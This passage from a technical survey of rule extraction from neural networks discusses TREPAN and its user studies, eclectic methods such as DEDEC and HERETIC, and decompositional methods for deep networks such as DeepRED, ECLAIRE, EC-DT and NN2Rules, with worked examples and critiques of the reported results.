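None of the differences is significant at the 5% level, because the test period is short. *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, an article on the same experiment, describes the tree as being as accurate as the network, which is fair for a gap of two days. The tree was also small, with 5 internal nodes and 14 references, while C4.5's tree had 103 of each.

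Fidelity was disappointing, reaching nearly 80% with the first node and hardly rising as the tree grew. The tree and the network therefore disagreed on roughly 43 days, and because they were almost equally accurate, each was right on about half of those days.

Craven argues that the tree nevertheless captured the main structure of the network's solution. He calculated the profit from trading on each method's forecasts, and the tree's profits closely followed the network's throughout the period. The best conventional tree earned about ten percentage points less. Each day's profit depends on how far the rate moved, so the similar profits mean that the tree and the network disagreed on days with small moves or that the effects of their disagreements cancelled out. The test covered only one period of 216 days, so luck could explain much of this.

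The other network controlled lifts. Crites and Barto had trained it in a simulated building with ten floors and four cars, where it outperformed the best hand-designed control methods. Its two outputs estimate the long-run reward for stopping at the next floor and for continuing past it, and the network takes the action with the higher estimate. The reward is lower when passengers wait longer.

Craven recorded 16,623 of the network's decisions during 30 simulated hours in which all passengers travelled down, and gave them to TREPAN. The resulting tree had four internal nodes and 14 references. It agreed with the network on 89.4% of decisions in new downward traffic, 90.8% when some passengers also travelled up, and 91.9% when the upward traffic doubled. Agreement therefore did not fall in traffic unlike the training data. But Craven does not report how often the network chose its more common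 action. If the network continued past a floor 85% of the time, a tree that always predicted "continue" would agree with it on 85% of decisions.

### Disagreements near the boundary

Craven plotted the lift network's two estimates for a random sample of decisions. The tree almost always chose the same action as the network when the estimates clearly favoured one action, and nearly all their disagreements occurred when the estimates were close together.

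This is expected when a simple description approximates a smooth function. Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, outputs x1 + x2 − 1, and predicts y when that output is above zero. A tree with the single test "x1 is above 0.5" disagrees with the network on a quarter of the input square. In that quarter, the network's output is 0.17 away from zero on average, compared with 0.39 where the two agree. The tree's boundary is slightly misplaced, and for most inputs between the two boundaries the network's output is close to zero.

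Craven suggests remedying such problems by giving the tree a third class. A lift tree could then output "stop", "continue" or "either", with "either" showing where the network has no strong preference.

How much the disagreements matter depends on what the outputs measure. The lift network's outputs estimate payoff, so if the estimates are accurate, choosing the slightly worse action lowers the payoff only a little. A diagnostic network's output is closer to a probability. An output of 0.51 means that the diagnosis is uncertain, and a wrong answer may still mean a missed disease. The tree is also least reliable for patients near the boundary, where a doctor most needs to see the reasons.

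Small effects can also add up, because the tree differs from the lift network on about one decision in ten and each decision changes where the cars will be a minute later. Craven measured agreement only in situations that arose while the network was in control. He did not let the tree run the lifts, so the experiment does not show how long passengers would have waited, or whether the tree would have led the cars into situations where it matches the network poorly.

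### Which parts of TREPAN mattered

Craven removed or changed one part of TREPAN at a time and measured fidelity on the six classification tasks as the trees grew to 31 nodes.

Removing the m-of-n tests usually lowered a tree's fidelity at a given number of nodes. The effect was largest on the promoters dataset, where a tree with a single m-of-n test matched the network better than much larger trees that tested one feature at a time. Craven acknowledges that the comparison favours m-of-n tests, because it counts a test on 28 features as one node. The comparison therefore shows that m-of-n tests save nodes, but not that they make trees easier to read.

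The extra queries helped on only three of the six tasks. Without them, the heart-disease and promoter trees fit all their training examples before reaching the size limit, and their fidelity often fell as they grew. On protein-coding DNA the queries made little difference, probably because TREPAN already had thousands of real examples to learn from.

Like the new models of the data further down the tree, best-first growth made little difference to fidelity. Craven compared it with adding a whole level at a time, which gives trees of 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 nodes, and the results were similar on every task. Best-first growth still lets the user stop at any size in between, which is useful when a tree of 15 nodes is too coarse and one of 31 is too long to read.

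### Can people use the trees?

Craven assumed that, other things being equal, people understand a smaller tree better. He cited psychological research showing that people prefer simple concepts, but he did not test any readers. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019), in *TREPAN Reloaded*, objected that a tree's size does not necessarily show how easily people can use it. They also noted that few studies of black-box explanations had measured understanding.

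Trepan Reloaded changes how TREPAN picks its tests. It uses an ontology, a formal map of the concepts in a subject, to give more weight to features that belong to general concepts. If a feature's concept covers s of the S concepts in the ontology, the program multiplies the feature's information gain by log s / log S. In an example loan ontology with 13 concepts, "loan applicant" covers 2 and keeps 27% of its gain. A feature missing from the ontology gets a gain of zero, so it can never appear in the tree.

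Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, tested trees from both programs on 63 volunteers. Each volunteer worked with trees about either loans or heart disease. In the classification task, they used a tree to classify a case. In the inspection task, they judged whether a statement such as "your level of education affects your eligibility for a loan" was true. In the comparison task, they rated which of two trees of the same size was easier to understand, and on the whole they favoured those from Trepan Reloaded. In the fourth task, they had to say what a person, such as a man with three children who was refused a loan, could do to change the outcome. The table covers the three tasks that had correct answers.

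| Task | Correct with TREPAN | Correct with Trepan Reloaded | Mean time with TREPAN | Mean time with Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge a statement | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Change the outcome | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

Craven's assumption is partly correct. People made more mistakes and took longer to respond when trees were larger, especially when they had to judge a statement. But the choice of features still mattered after Confalonieri and colleagues controlled for the trees' complexity, so the number of nodes or leaves doesn't fully measure how readable a tree is.

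People misclassified 13% of cases when reading plain TREPAN trees, even though the task only required following one path from the root to a leaf. The TREPAN trees in the study agreed with their networks on about 91% of test cases. If the readers' errors and the trees' errors are unrelated, someone who used such a tree to predict the network's answer would be right about 80% of the time. The same calculation gives about 86% for Trepan Reloaded, because people read its trees more accurately, and this outweighs a loss of at most about one percentage point in fidelity.

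However, Trepan Reloaded left credit history and education out of its loan tree because the loan ontology had no concepts for them, although both appear in a plain TREPAN tree for the same problem. An applicant therefore cannot tell from the new tree whether the network considers credit history. Fidelity fell by only 0.1 points on loans, which shows how little it can reflect such an omission.

The volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and 28 of the 63 had a doctorate, so other readers might do worse. The study's measure of complexity counts leaves and branches but does not include the number of conditions inside a test, so it does not indicate how well people would cope with a 14-of-28 test.

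Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, tested readers with more relevant training, 46 graduate students who knew machine learning. Like TREPAN, their extraction program generates new cases for each node and queries the model about them, but it tests only one feature at a time. They used it to describe a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) that predicted diabetes risk. The students answered questions about a 31-node tree and about a list of if-then rules for the same forest. They answered at least as accurately with the tree, even though, as Confalonieri and colleagues point out, it was much larger than the list. The list was difficult partly because each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed.

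Bastani and colleagues also report that their tree helped them find a causal problem in what the forest had learned, which a physician confirmed. Finding such problems is closer to what an engineer wants from extraction than answering a set question quickly. To test stability, they extracted ten trees for the diabetes problem and compared them in pairs. On average, 52% of the corresponding nodes were identical with 2,000 sampled cases per test, and 67% with 20,000. People who read different extracted trees may therefore come away with different accounts of the model.

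Researchers have since applied tree extraction to language models. The case study in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) is gender bias in models based on BERT, a widely used language network. Anyone using such a tree to look for bias would need to know whether an unexpected test reflects the model or only one run of the extraction program.

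## Eclectic methods

TREPAN has to infer which inputs matter from a network's outputs, even if the weights already show that most have little effect. An eclectic method can use the weights to narrow the problem before it starts learning. Andrews, Tickle and Diederich gave the label this sense in a chapter of Dybowski and Gant's *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks* (2001), applying it to methods that use knowledge of the network "to complement a symbolic learning algorithm". Later in the chapter they use it more loosely, for techniques that combine elements of the other two types, and concede that the category is "a somewhat diffuse group".

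### How DEDEC works

DEDEC, short for "decision detection", fits the narrower definition best. Tickle and Diederich, who had helped to devise the label, developed the method with Orlowski and described it in 1994 and again in *DEDEC* (1996). According to the chapter in Dybowski and Gant, it has three phases:

1. Train a feed-forward network by backpropagation.
2. Analyse the weights to find the inputs that influence the output most, and the functional dependencies, which are sets of inputs whose values settle the output whatever the others are.
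3. Use these findings to select cases, let the network classify them, and give the results to a symbolic learning program, which produces the rules.

Duch adds that the rules use only the important features.

DEDEC has two techniques for the second phase. One adapts an algorithm from linear programming. The other builds on a 1991 calculation by Garson, which gives each input a share of the network's total weight. For a network with one hidden layer and one output unit, the usual formula is

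share_i = Σ_j |v_j| · (|w_ji| / Σ_k |w_jk|) / Σ_j |v_j|

Here w_ji is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and v_j is the weight from that hidden unit to the output. The formula divides each hidden unit's influence among the inputs in proportion to the size of their weights, then adds up each input's shares. Unlike Tchoumatchenko and Ganascia's method, it ignores signs, so two strong paths with opposite signs do not cancel.

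The chapter gives no accuracy or fidelity figures for DEDEC, so it provides no evidence that analysing the weights first leads to better rules than querying the network alone.

### Eight queries instead of 1,024

A small example shows what the ranking can save. A network has ten on-off inputs and one output unit, which predicts y if its net input is above zero. The weights are 4 for each of x1, x2 and x3, 1 for x4, and 0 for the other six inputs. Because the network has no hidden layer, an input's share is its weight divided by the total of 13, or about 31% for each of the first three inputs and 8% for x4.

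Trying every input would take 2^10 = 1,024 queries. If the method keeps only the top three inputs and holds the other seven at false, it needs 2^3 = 8. Whether those eight answers are enough depends on the bias:

| Number true among x1, x2, x3 | Net input, bias −6, x4 false | Net input, bias −6, x4 true | Net input, bias −8.5, x4 false | Net input, bias −8.5, x4 true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −5 | −8.5 | −7.5 |
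| 1 | −2 | −1 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

With a bias of −6, x4 never changes the class, so the eight queries give the exact rule "y if at least 2 of x1, x2 and x3". With a bias of −8.5, x4 decides the class whenever exactly two of the first three inputs are true. The eight queries then give "y if x1 and x2 and x3", which is wrong on 192 of the 1,024 inputs. Keeping x4 would have taken only 16 queries and given an exact description. The ranking cannot distinguish the two cases, because Garson's formula leaves out the biases and gives both networks the same shares.

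The method can detect the error with little computation. If it compares the rule with the network on 20 random inputs, it has a 98% chance of finding at least one disagreement. It would still have to work out which input was missing.

Weight shares can also mislead in trained networks. In the symmetry detector of Rumelhart and colleagues, the weights from the three mirror-image pairs have sizes in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. Each input's share is therefore about 7%, 14% or 29%, although a mismatch in any pair makes the pattern asymmetrical. A method that kept only the top four inputs, and held the other pair at equal values, would classify a pattern as symmetrical whenever the two kept pairs match. It would misclassify 8 of the 64 possible patterns.

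### RULENEG and the limits of single changes

RULENEG (Pop, Hayward and Diederich, 1994) does not use the network's weights, so it cannot use small weights to decide which inputs to skip. Starting from the case where only x1, x2 and x4 are true, it finds the valid rule "if x1 and x2 and x4, then y" in 11 queries to the network with a bias of −8.5.

As with the five-input network, RULENEG goes wrong when the starting case meets more conditions than its class requires. If x3 is also true, flipping any single input leaves the class unchanged, so the rule becomes "always y", which is wrong on 69% of the inputs. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (Al Iqbal, 2011) describes OSRE, a successor to RULENEG that also handles ordinal and continuous inputs. OSRE too searches along one input at a time, so it presumably shares this weakness.

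Craven and Shavlik's 1994 program avoids the mistake by using subset queries. It takes a case that no rule covers yet and turns all its values into the conditions of a rule. It then goes through the conditions one at a time, dropping each only if the network gives the same class to every input that the shorter rule covers. Starting from the case on which RULENEG fails, it can drop x1, because x2, x3 and x4 together still give a net input of at least 0.5. It must then keep those three, but it drops the six inputs with zero weight, which leaves the valid rule "if x2 and x3 and x4, then y".

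For a single unit, the program answers each of these subset queries by adding up the weights, so every rule it accepts is valid. DEDEC instead uses the weights to choose its queries, and a bad choice can produce wrong rules.

### HERETIC

Al Iqbal's own method, HERETIC, combines the two older approaches in another way. It learns from examples, as TREPAN does, but it does so separately for each unit:

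1. Train the network with a very steep logistic function, so that every unit is almost always close to 0 or 1.
2. Run the training examples through the network and record each unit's inputs and output.
3. Use C4.5 to learn a decision tree for each hidden and output unit from its record.
4. Convert the trees into rules and substitute them into one another until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Shorten the result with Espresso, a program that simplifies logical formulas.

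The last step would, for instance, replace "A and B, or A and not B" with "A".

Al Iqbal estimates that the running time grows in proportion to n·h²·u, where n is the number of examples, h the number of units in the largest layer and u the number of units in the network. This is far less than the exponential time Subset can take, but the estimate leaves out the substitution step, in which the number of rules can multiply from layer to layer. An ordinary network also needs retraining first because of the steep function, so Craven's objection to special training applies here too.

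Al Iqbal compared HERETIC with TREPAN and with FERNN, a decompositional method that prunes the network. The tests used fixed training and test sets for the MONK's problems and tenfold cross-validation for the rest, with 20 repetitions.

| Problem | Network's accuracy | HERETIC's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | HERETIC's fidelity | TREPAN's fidelity | FERNN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
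| Promoters | 94.8% | 94.8% | 85.4% | 99.4% | 94.2% | 87.6% |
| Breast cancer | 95.6% | 95.9% | 91.2% | 98.4% | 94.6% | 97.8% |
| Heart disease | 87.8% | 85.3% | 78.4% | 99.1% | 89.3% | 93.5% |
| Votes in Congress | 96.4% | 96.5% | 90.2% | 99.3% | 95.1% | 97.9% |
| MONK's 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| MONK's 2 | 98.8% | 97.5% | 87.9% | 98.7% | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| MONK's 3 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 95.4% | 99.2% | 93.2% | 99.6% |

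HERETIC had higher fidelity than TREPAN on all seven problems and higher fidelity than FERNN on six. FERNN had lower fidelity than TREPAN on promoters and the first MONK's problem, although Al Iqbal writes that TREPAN did worst on every problem.

The figures also contradict one another. On heart disease, the network was 2.5 points more accurate than HERETIC's rules, so the two must have disagreed on at least 2.5% of cases, but a fidelity of 99.1% means they disagreed on only 0.9%. Similarly, on the promoter data, the accuracies of TREPAN and the network differ by 9.4 points, but TREPAN's fidelity implies disagreement on only 5.8% of cases. On the first and third MONK's problems, the network classified every test case correctly, so each method's accuracy and fidelity should be identical, but TREPAN's differ by one and two points. Perhaps Al Iqbal measured fidelity and accuracy on different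 cases. These inconsistencies make the table weak evidence for small differences between the methods.

Al Iqbal argues that learning a tree from a network is at least as hard as learning one from the data, so a method like TREPAN gains little. In these tests C4.5 was indeed more accurate than TREPAN on five of the seven problems, including promoters, heart disease and votes, where Craven had found TREPAN more accurate. TREPAN's settings could explain the difference, but Al Iqbal does not give them. Al Iqbal also claims that HERETIC's simplification step ensures a compact set of rules, but does not report how many rules it produced.

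### How surveys apply the label

HERETIC is decompositional because it describes units one by one and combines the descriptions. It also meets the narrower definition of "eclectic", because it uses the network's structure to help a symbolic learner. Al Iqbal calls it eclectic because it learns each unit's rules from examples instead of analysing the weights. CRED, an earlier method, also learns a decision tree for each unit. Zilke, who extended it to deeper networks, lists CRED as decompositional, as do Lal and Mithal (2022) in *NN2Rules* and El Mekkaoui and colleagues.

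In their chapter, Andrews, Tickle and Diederich apply all three labels to Craven and Shavlik's 1994 program. They first write that the program is pedagogical if it uses validity interval analysis (VIA) to answer subset queries and decompositional if it uses Fu's KT. Two pages later, they cite the version with KT as a prominent example of an eclectic technique. Zhou calls the program eclectic without mentioning the two versions, while *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) credits it with introducing the pedagogical approach.

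Surveys also disagree about VIA. The chapter in Dybowski and Gant calls it "the epitome of a pedagogical approach", although VIA needs every weight in the network. Zhou and Lal and Mithal also list it as pedagogical, but El Mekkaoui and colleagues list it as eclectic.

Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. The last three columns show which methods each definition would include:

| Source | What makes a method eclectic | DEDEC | VIA | HERETIC |
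|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews, Tickle and Diederich, narrower version | Knowledge of the network's internals helps a symbolic learner | yes | no | yes |
| El Mekkaoui and colleagues | It examines the units but writes rules directly from inputs to outputs | yes | yes | no |
| Lal and Mithal | It writes rules for parts of the network larger than a unit and combines them | no | no | no |
| Al Iqbal | It analyses the network's units but learns the rules by training | yes | no | yes |

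Lal and Mithal's definition is closer to "compositional", a label Tickle and colleagues added in 1998. Zhou explains that compositional methods did not count as eclectic because no part of them is pedagogical.

In the narrower sense, an eclectic method is one in which a learner gets help from the network's internals. DEDEC is an example, though HERETIC shows that this category overlaps with the decompositional one. The review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues uses the label more as a catch-all. Its eclectic methods include VIA, which proves rules; DEDEC, which ranks inputs; and tree regularization, which changes the training so that the network behaves more like a decision tree. The BRAINNE family appears under both "eclectic" and "decompositional", depending on the version. In that review, the label "eclectic" indicates that a method needs access to the network's internals, but not whether it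 queries the network, proves its rules or requires special training.

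## The three labels in deep networks

Andrews and colleagues devised their labels when most extraction methods dealt with a single hidden layer. A deep network has several, so a method that describes units one by one needs more steps to produce rules that mention only inputs. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) compared 14 methods and found only one, DeepRED, that targeted deep networks. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reported in 2023 that most methods were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers.

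### CRED and DeepRED

DeepRED extends CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto presented in 2001 for networks with one hidden layer. CRED first learns a decision tree that predicts the network's class from the activations of the hidden units. One path through this tree might give the rule "if h1 > 0.6 and h2 ≤ 0.3, then y". CRED takes these thresholds from the tree, whereas NeuroRule clusters the activations beforehand. CRED then marks every training example for which h1 exceeds 0.6 and learns a second tree that predicts the mark from the network's inputs. A third tree does the same for h2 ≤ 0.3. Substituting the paths of these two trees into the first rule gives rules about the inputs alone.

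DeepRED, by Zilke and colleagues, applies this procedure to one hidden layer after another. It starts with rules that predict the class from the last hidden layer, then replaces each condition in those rules with rules about the layer before, until it reaches the inputs. According to Hailesilassie, it also prunes the less important parts of the network to make extraction easier.

The trouble lies in the substitution, as Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, explain. A condition can have several replacements, and the program has to combine each of them with every replacement for the other conditions in the same rule. Suppose that each condition has three replacement rules and that each of those has two conditions. In a network with three hidden layers, a single rule about the last one then grows as follows:

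| What the rules describe | Number of rules | Conditions in each rule |
|---|---|---|
| Third hidden layer | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 9 | 4 |
| First hidden layer | 729 | 8 |
| Inputs | 4,782,969 | 16 |

Many of these combinations would contradict themselves or repeat others, so the final set would be smaller, but it would still grow exponentially with the number of layers. REM-D, a later version by Shams and colleagues, substitutes each set of rules as soon as it has extracted them, which saves memory but does not stop the rules from multiplying. Errors can also build up, because each tree only approximates the condition it replaces.

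### ECLAIRE

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed ECLAIRE to avoid substituting layer by layer:

1. Run the training examples through the network, and record the predicted class and the activations in every hidden layer.
2. For each hidden layer, learn rules that predict the class from that layer's activations.
3. For each of these rules, mark the examples that meet all its conditions, and learn new rules that predict the mark from the inputs.
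4. Give the new rules the class of the rule they replace, and add them to the final set.

A new case gets the class that most of the applicable rules predict, or a default class if no rule applies.

For the rule "if h1 > 0.6 and h2 ≤ 0.3, then y", ECLAIRE marks the examples that meet both conditions and learns a single tree for both conditions together. If that tree yields five rules, those five replace the original, whichever layer it came from. The total number of replacement rules is therefore the sum of the numbers for each original rule rather than their product.

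With C5.0, the successor to C4.5, as the tree learner, the running time grows at most in proportion to

d · N³ · m

where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training examples and m the largest number of activations in any layer. Doubling the number of layers doubles this bound, but doubling the number of examples multiplies it by eight. The program can process the layers in parallel because it never relates one to another. For the same reason, its rules do not show how a later layer uses the results of an earlier one.

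### Six comparisons

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with a version of DeepRED that also used C5.0. They also included a simple pedagogical method that relabels the training examples with the network's predictions and trains C5.0 on them. The tasks were an artificial exclusive-or problem, two classifications of breast tumours from gene activity, two particle-physics problems (MAGIC and MiniBooNE) and recognising 26 letters.

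| Task | Units in each hidden layer | Fidelity, pedagogical | Fidelity, DeepRED | Fidelity, ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 64, 32, 16 | 53.0% | 88.1% | 91.4% |
| Tumours, immune markers | 128, 16 | 93.0% | 92.3% | 94.7% |
| Tumours, tissue type | 128, 16 | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| MAGIC | 64, 32, 16 | 85.4% | 81.0% | 87.4% |
| MiniBooNE | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 94.1% | 86.4% | 94.6% |
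| Letters | 128, 64 | 60.3% | 4.1% | 55.7% |

The number of rules and the running time, on a 2016 laptop, varied much more:

| Task | Rules, pedagogical | Rules, DeepRED | Rules, ECLAIRE | Time, pedagogical | Time, DeepRED | Time, ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 9,150 | 87 | 0.2 s | 391 s | 4 s |
| Tumours, immune markers | 22 | 4,141 | 48 | 21 s | 329 s | 61 s |
| Tumours, tissue type | 13 | 599 | 30 | 17 s | 523 s | 54 s |
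| MAGIC | 58 | 5,143 | 396 | 3 s | 708 s | 58 s |
| MiniBooNE | 151 | 263 | 1,485 | 87 s | 3,983 s | 2,931 s |
| Letters | 468 | 16,203 | 1,219 | 5 s | 2,849 s | 473 s |

ECLAIRE was faster than DeepRED on every task and at least as faithful. DeepRED did worst on letters, where it scored about as well as guessing among the 26 classes. Most of its runs on the larger tasks exceeded a six-hour limit, so the researchers had to keep its trees small. On letters, a node could split only if it held at least 30% of the examples, which allows far too few leaves for 26 classes.

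DeepRED's rule sets also varied widely in size. On exclusive-or, the standard deviation over five runs was about 16,000 rules, compared with 16 for ECLAIRE. Shams and colleagues had attributed such variation to differences between the trained networks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues think the substitution causes it, because the effect of a small change in one tree multiplies with each later combination.

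The comparison with the pedagogical method is less favourable to ECLAIRE, which had a clear advantage only on the exclusive-or problem. In that problem, the class depends on whether exactly one of the first two inputs exceeds 0.5, and eight other inputs are irrelevant. Neither of the first two inputs alone gives any information about the class, so C5.0 found no useful first test and always predicted the same class. The network's hidden layers had already combined the two inputs, which made rules about their activations much easier to learn. On the other five tasks, ECLAIRE gained at most two percentage points of fidelity and lost almost five on letters. It needed two to ten times as many rules on these tasks and took 3 to 100 times as long.

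The pedagogical method was also a weak representative of its kind, because it used only the 1,000 available exclusive-or examples, whereas TREPAN would have generated more. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that decision trees need a large training set for this kind of problem.

Treating the inputs as one more layer in step 2 raised ECLAIRE's fidelity on letters to 64.7%, above the pedagogical method's 60.3%. Applying step 2 to the inputs is the pedagogical method, so the researchers call this version eclectic. Its rules were still only 64.9% accurate, compared with 95% for the network.

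### Exact conversion of rectified linear networks

Both DeepRED and ECLAIRE learn from activations on the training examples, so neither can guarantee anything about other inputs. Networks of rectified linear units allow an exact description. A rectified linear unit outputs its net input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For a fixed set of active units, every step is a weighted sum, so the whole network computes a single weighted sum of its inputs. Each pattern of active units that can occur therefore defines a region of the input space in which the network is linear.

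A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows how this works:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.5)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

The output unit's net input is h1 − 2·h2 − 0.25, and the network predicts y if this is positive. There are four patterns to check:

| h1 | h2 | Region | Output unit's net input | Network predicts y if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5 | −0.25 | never |
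| active | inactive | 0.5 < x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 + x2 − 0.75 | x1 + x2 > 0.75 |
| active | active | x1 + x2 > 1 | 1.25 − x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 < 1.25 |
| inactive | active | none | – | – |

The last pattern cannot occur, because it would require the sum to be at most 0.5 and also above 1. The other three give the exact rule "y if x1 + x2 lies between 0.75 and 1.25". On/off rules like KT's could not express this, because both hidden units are active when the sum is 1.1 and when it is 1.4, but the network predicts y only at 1.1.

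Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, turned this idea into an algorithm called EC-DT. Its tree has one level for each hidden unit, and each level tests whether that unit's net input is positive. On the "no" branch, the program sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero. It then multiplies the remaining weights together to express the next layer's net inputs as weighted sums of the original inputs. Finally, it discards every path whose conditions contradict one another.

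### How the number of rules grows

A network with n hidden units has 2^n patterns, so EC-DT's tree grows exponentially with the size of the network. But few of these patterns may be possible. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer divides the plane along a straight line, and five lines create at most 16 regions, not 32. A second layer of five units can cut each region into at most 16 pieces, which gives at most 256 regions instead of 1,024.

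Nguyen and colleagues tested networks of this size, with two hidden layers of five units, on 20 tasks. On one of them, an artificial problem with two inputs and a curved class boundary, EC-DT produced an average of 13.4 rules after pruning. On 17 standard data sets, the averages ranged from 9.5 to 110 rules.

They compared EC-DT with C5.0 and with a hybrid of their own, Extended C-Net. The hybrid learns a C5.0 tree from the activations of the last hidden layer and then uses the weights to translate its conditions into weighted sums of the inputs. Four of the tasks show the range of results:

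| Task | Fidelity, C5.0 | Fidelity, Extended C-Net | Fidelity, EC-DT | Rules, C5.0 | Rules, Extended C-Net | Rules, EC-DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room occupancy | 99.95% | 99.96% | 100% | 2.5 | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Human skin in images | 91.9% | 92.6% | 100% | 48.3 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Balance scale | 84.6% | 97.5% | 100% | 19.0 | 9.2 | 20.4 |
| Driving sheep | 92.7% | 98.3% | 100% | 1,098 | 347 | 282 |

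In the last task, a network steered a simulated sheepdog. C5.0 had to approximate slanted boundaries with boxes and needed almost four times as many rules as the exact description. For room occupancy, where a simple boundary separates the classes well, the exact description offered almost no benefit and required eleven extra rules.

The exact rules are much harder to read. One of C5.0's rules for skin has three conditions: blue above 92, green at most 157 and red above 231. An EC-DT rule for the same class has eleven, and the first is

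−0.47·blue + 1.51·green + 0.04·red > −5.23

Nguyen and colleagues respond by drawing the regions on a colour map, with red fixed at 255. This works well for three inputs, but drawing a two-dimensional map of a problem with thirty inputs would require fixing 28 of them.

EC-DT would also be impractical for ECLAIRE's largest network, MiniBooNE, which has 248 hidden units and therefore about 4.5 × 10⁷⁴ patterns. Most of these are surely impossible, but EC-DT as published builds the full tree before it removes the contradictions.

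### NN2Rules

If every input is categorical, exact rules can be written without weighted sums. Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network with two rectified linear hidden units that predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour and size. NN2Rules converts this network into two rules for "ripe", one for red and medium tomatoes and one for red and big ones.

The program works forwards from the inputs. For each unit in the first hidden layer, it lists the combinations of feature values that make the unit active or inactive, and the weighted sum the unit computes for each. For a unit in a later layer, it combines the lists of all the units that feed that unit, adds their weighted sums and finds when the total is positive.

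Combining the lists could take as much computation as DeepRED's substitution, since six units with 100 rules each allow 100⁶, or a trillion, combinations. NN2Rules avoids most of this work by writing the conditions of every rule in the same order, starting with the first feature. Two rules can then apply to the same case only if the shorter one matches the beginning of the longer one. After sorting the lists, the program can merge two of them in a single pass, and the merged list is at most as long as the two combined.

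The fixed order splits general rules into many specific ones. If the class depends only on the third feature, and the first two have three values each, the program writes nine rules when one would be enough. Lal and Mithal acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for a better order.

The experiments used networks with hidden layers of six and three units. The full list of rules always agreed with the network. The experiments also included a short list, which kept only the rules that covered at least one training example, and a simplified TREPAN that did not generate new inputs.

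| Task | Possible inputs | Rules, full list | Rules, short list | Fidelity, short list | Fidelity, simplified TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% |

The full list for income is about seven times as long as a list of the 1,793 distinct positive training cases. Unlike the training cases, it covers every possible input, but nobody would read all of it.

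Using the short list instead is risky for an engineer looking for the network's mistakes. On test cases that the network got wrong, the short list reproduced the network's answer 98% of the time for income but only 53% for nursery admission and 54% for cars. Lal and Mithal argue that decompositional methods explain errors better because they don't depend on the training data. This holds for the full list but not for the short list, which does depend on the training data. On nursery admission, the simplified TREPAN reproduced 87.5% of the errors, compared with the short list's 53%.

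### A pedagogical method from 2026

In *From MLPs to Logic* (July 2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie presented a method that does not examine a network's hidden layers. It trains a decision tree on the network's predictions, converts the tree's paths into logical rules and removes the rules that contribute little. They tested it on two medical problems, one of which used a breast-cancer data set of 569 cases with 30 measurements each.

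| Problem | Network's accuracy | All extracted rules | Accuracy with all rules | Selected rules | Accuracy with selected rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94% | 14 | 89% | 4 | 92% |
| Diabetes | 77% | 31 | 72% | 8 | 73% |

The researchers explain that the translation is exact only in the step from the tree to the rules. The tree approximates the network.

Their selection also favours accuracy over fidelity. To find out which rules mattered, they removed one, two or three at a time and measured how the accuracy changed. A rule that faithfully copied one of the network's mistakes would count as harmful, so they might discard it. Testing every single, pair and triple took 469 trials for 14 rules and would take 4,991 for 31. The procedure would be infeasible for rule sets as large as DeepRED's.

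### What "decompositional" covers now

The answers to the three questions behind the labels show how far these methods differ:

| Method | Label its designers use | Reads the weights? | Writes rules for single units? | Learns from the network's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRED | decompositional | no, records activations | yes | yes |
| ECLAIRE | decompositional | no, records activations | no, describes conditions on a whole layer | yes |
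| EC-DT | decompositional | yes | yes, as weighted sums | no |
| NN2Rules | decompositional | yes | yes | no |
| Extended C-Net | eclectic | yes | yes, as weighted sums | yes |
| Alsowail and colleagues | pedagogical | no | no | yes |

EC-DT and NN2Rules resemble KT, which also derives its rules from the weights. ECLAIRE is more like TREPAN, except that it needs access to the hidden activations. ECLAIRE does not meet the usual definition of "decompositional" because it does not describe individual units. "Compositional", the 1998 label for methods that analyse groups of units, is closer, but Zhou's account of it does not allow for ECLAIRE's pedagogical part.

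El Mekkaoui and colleagues question whether describing single units can explain a deep network. They argue that decompositional methods treat each hidden unit as an on/off variable for a meaningful concept, whereas networks learn distributed representations. The right intermediate terms may therefore be patterns across groups of units.

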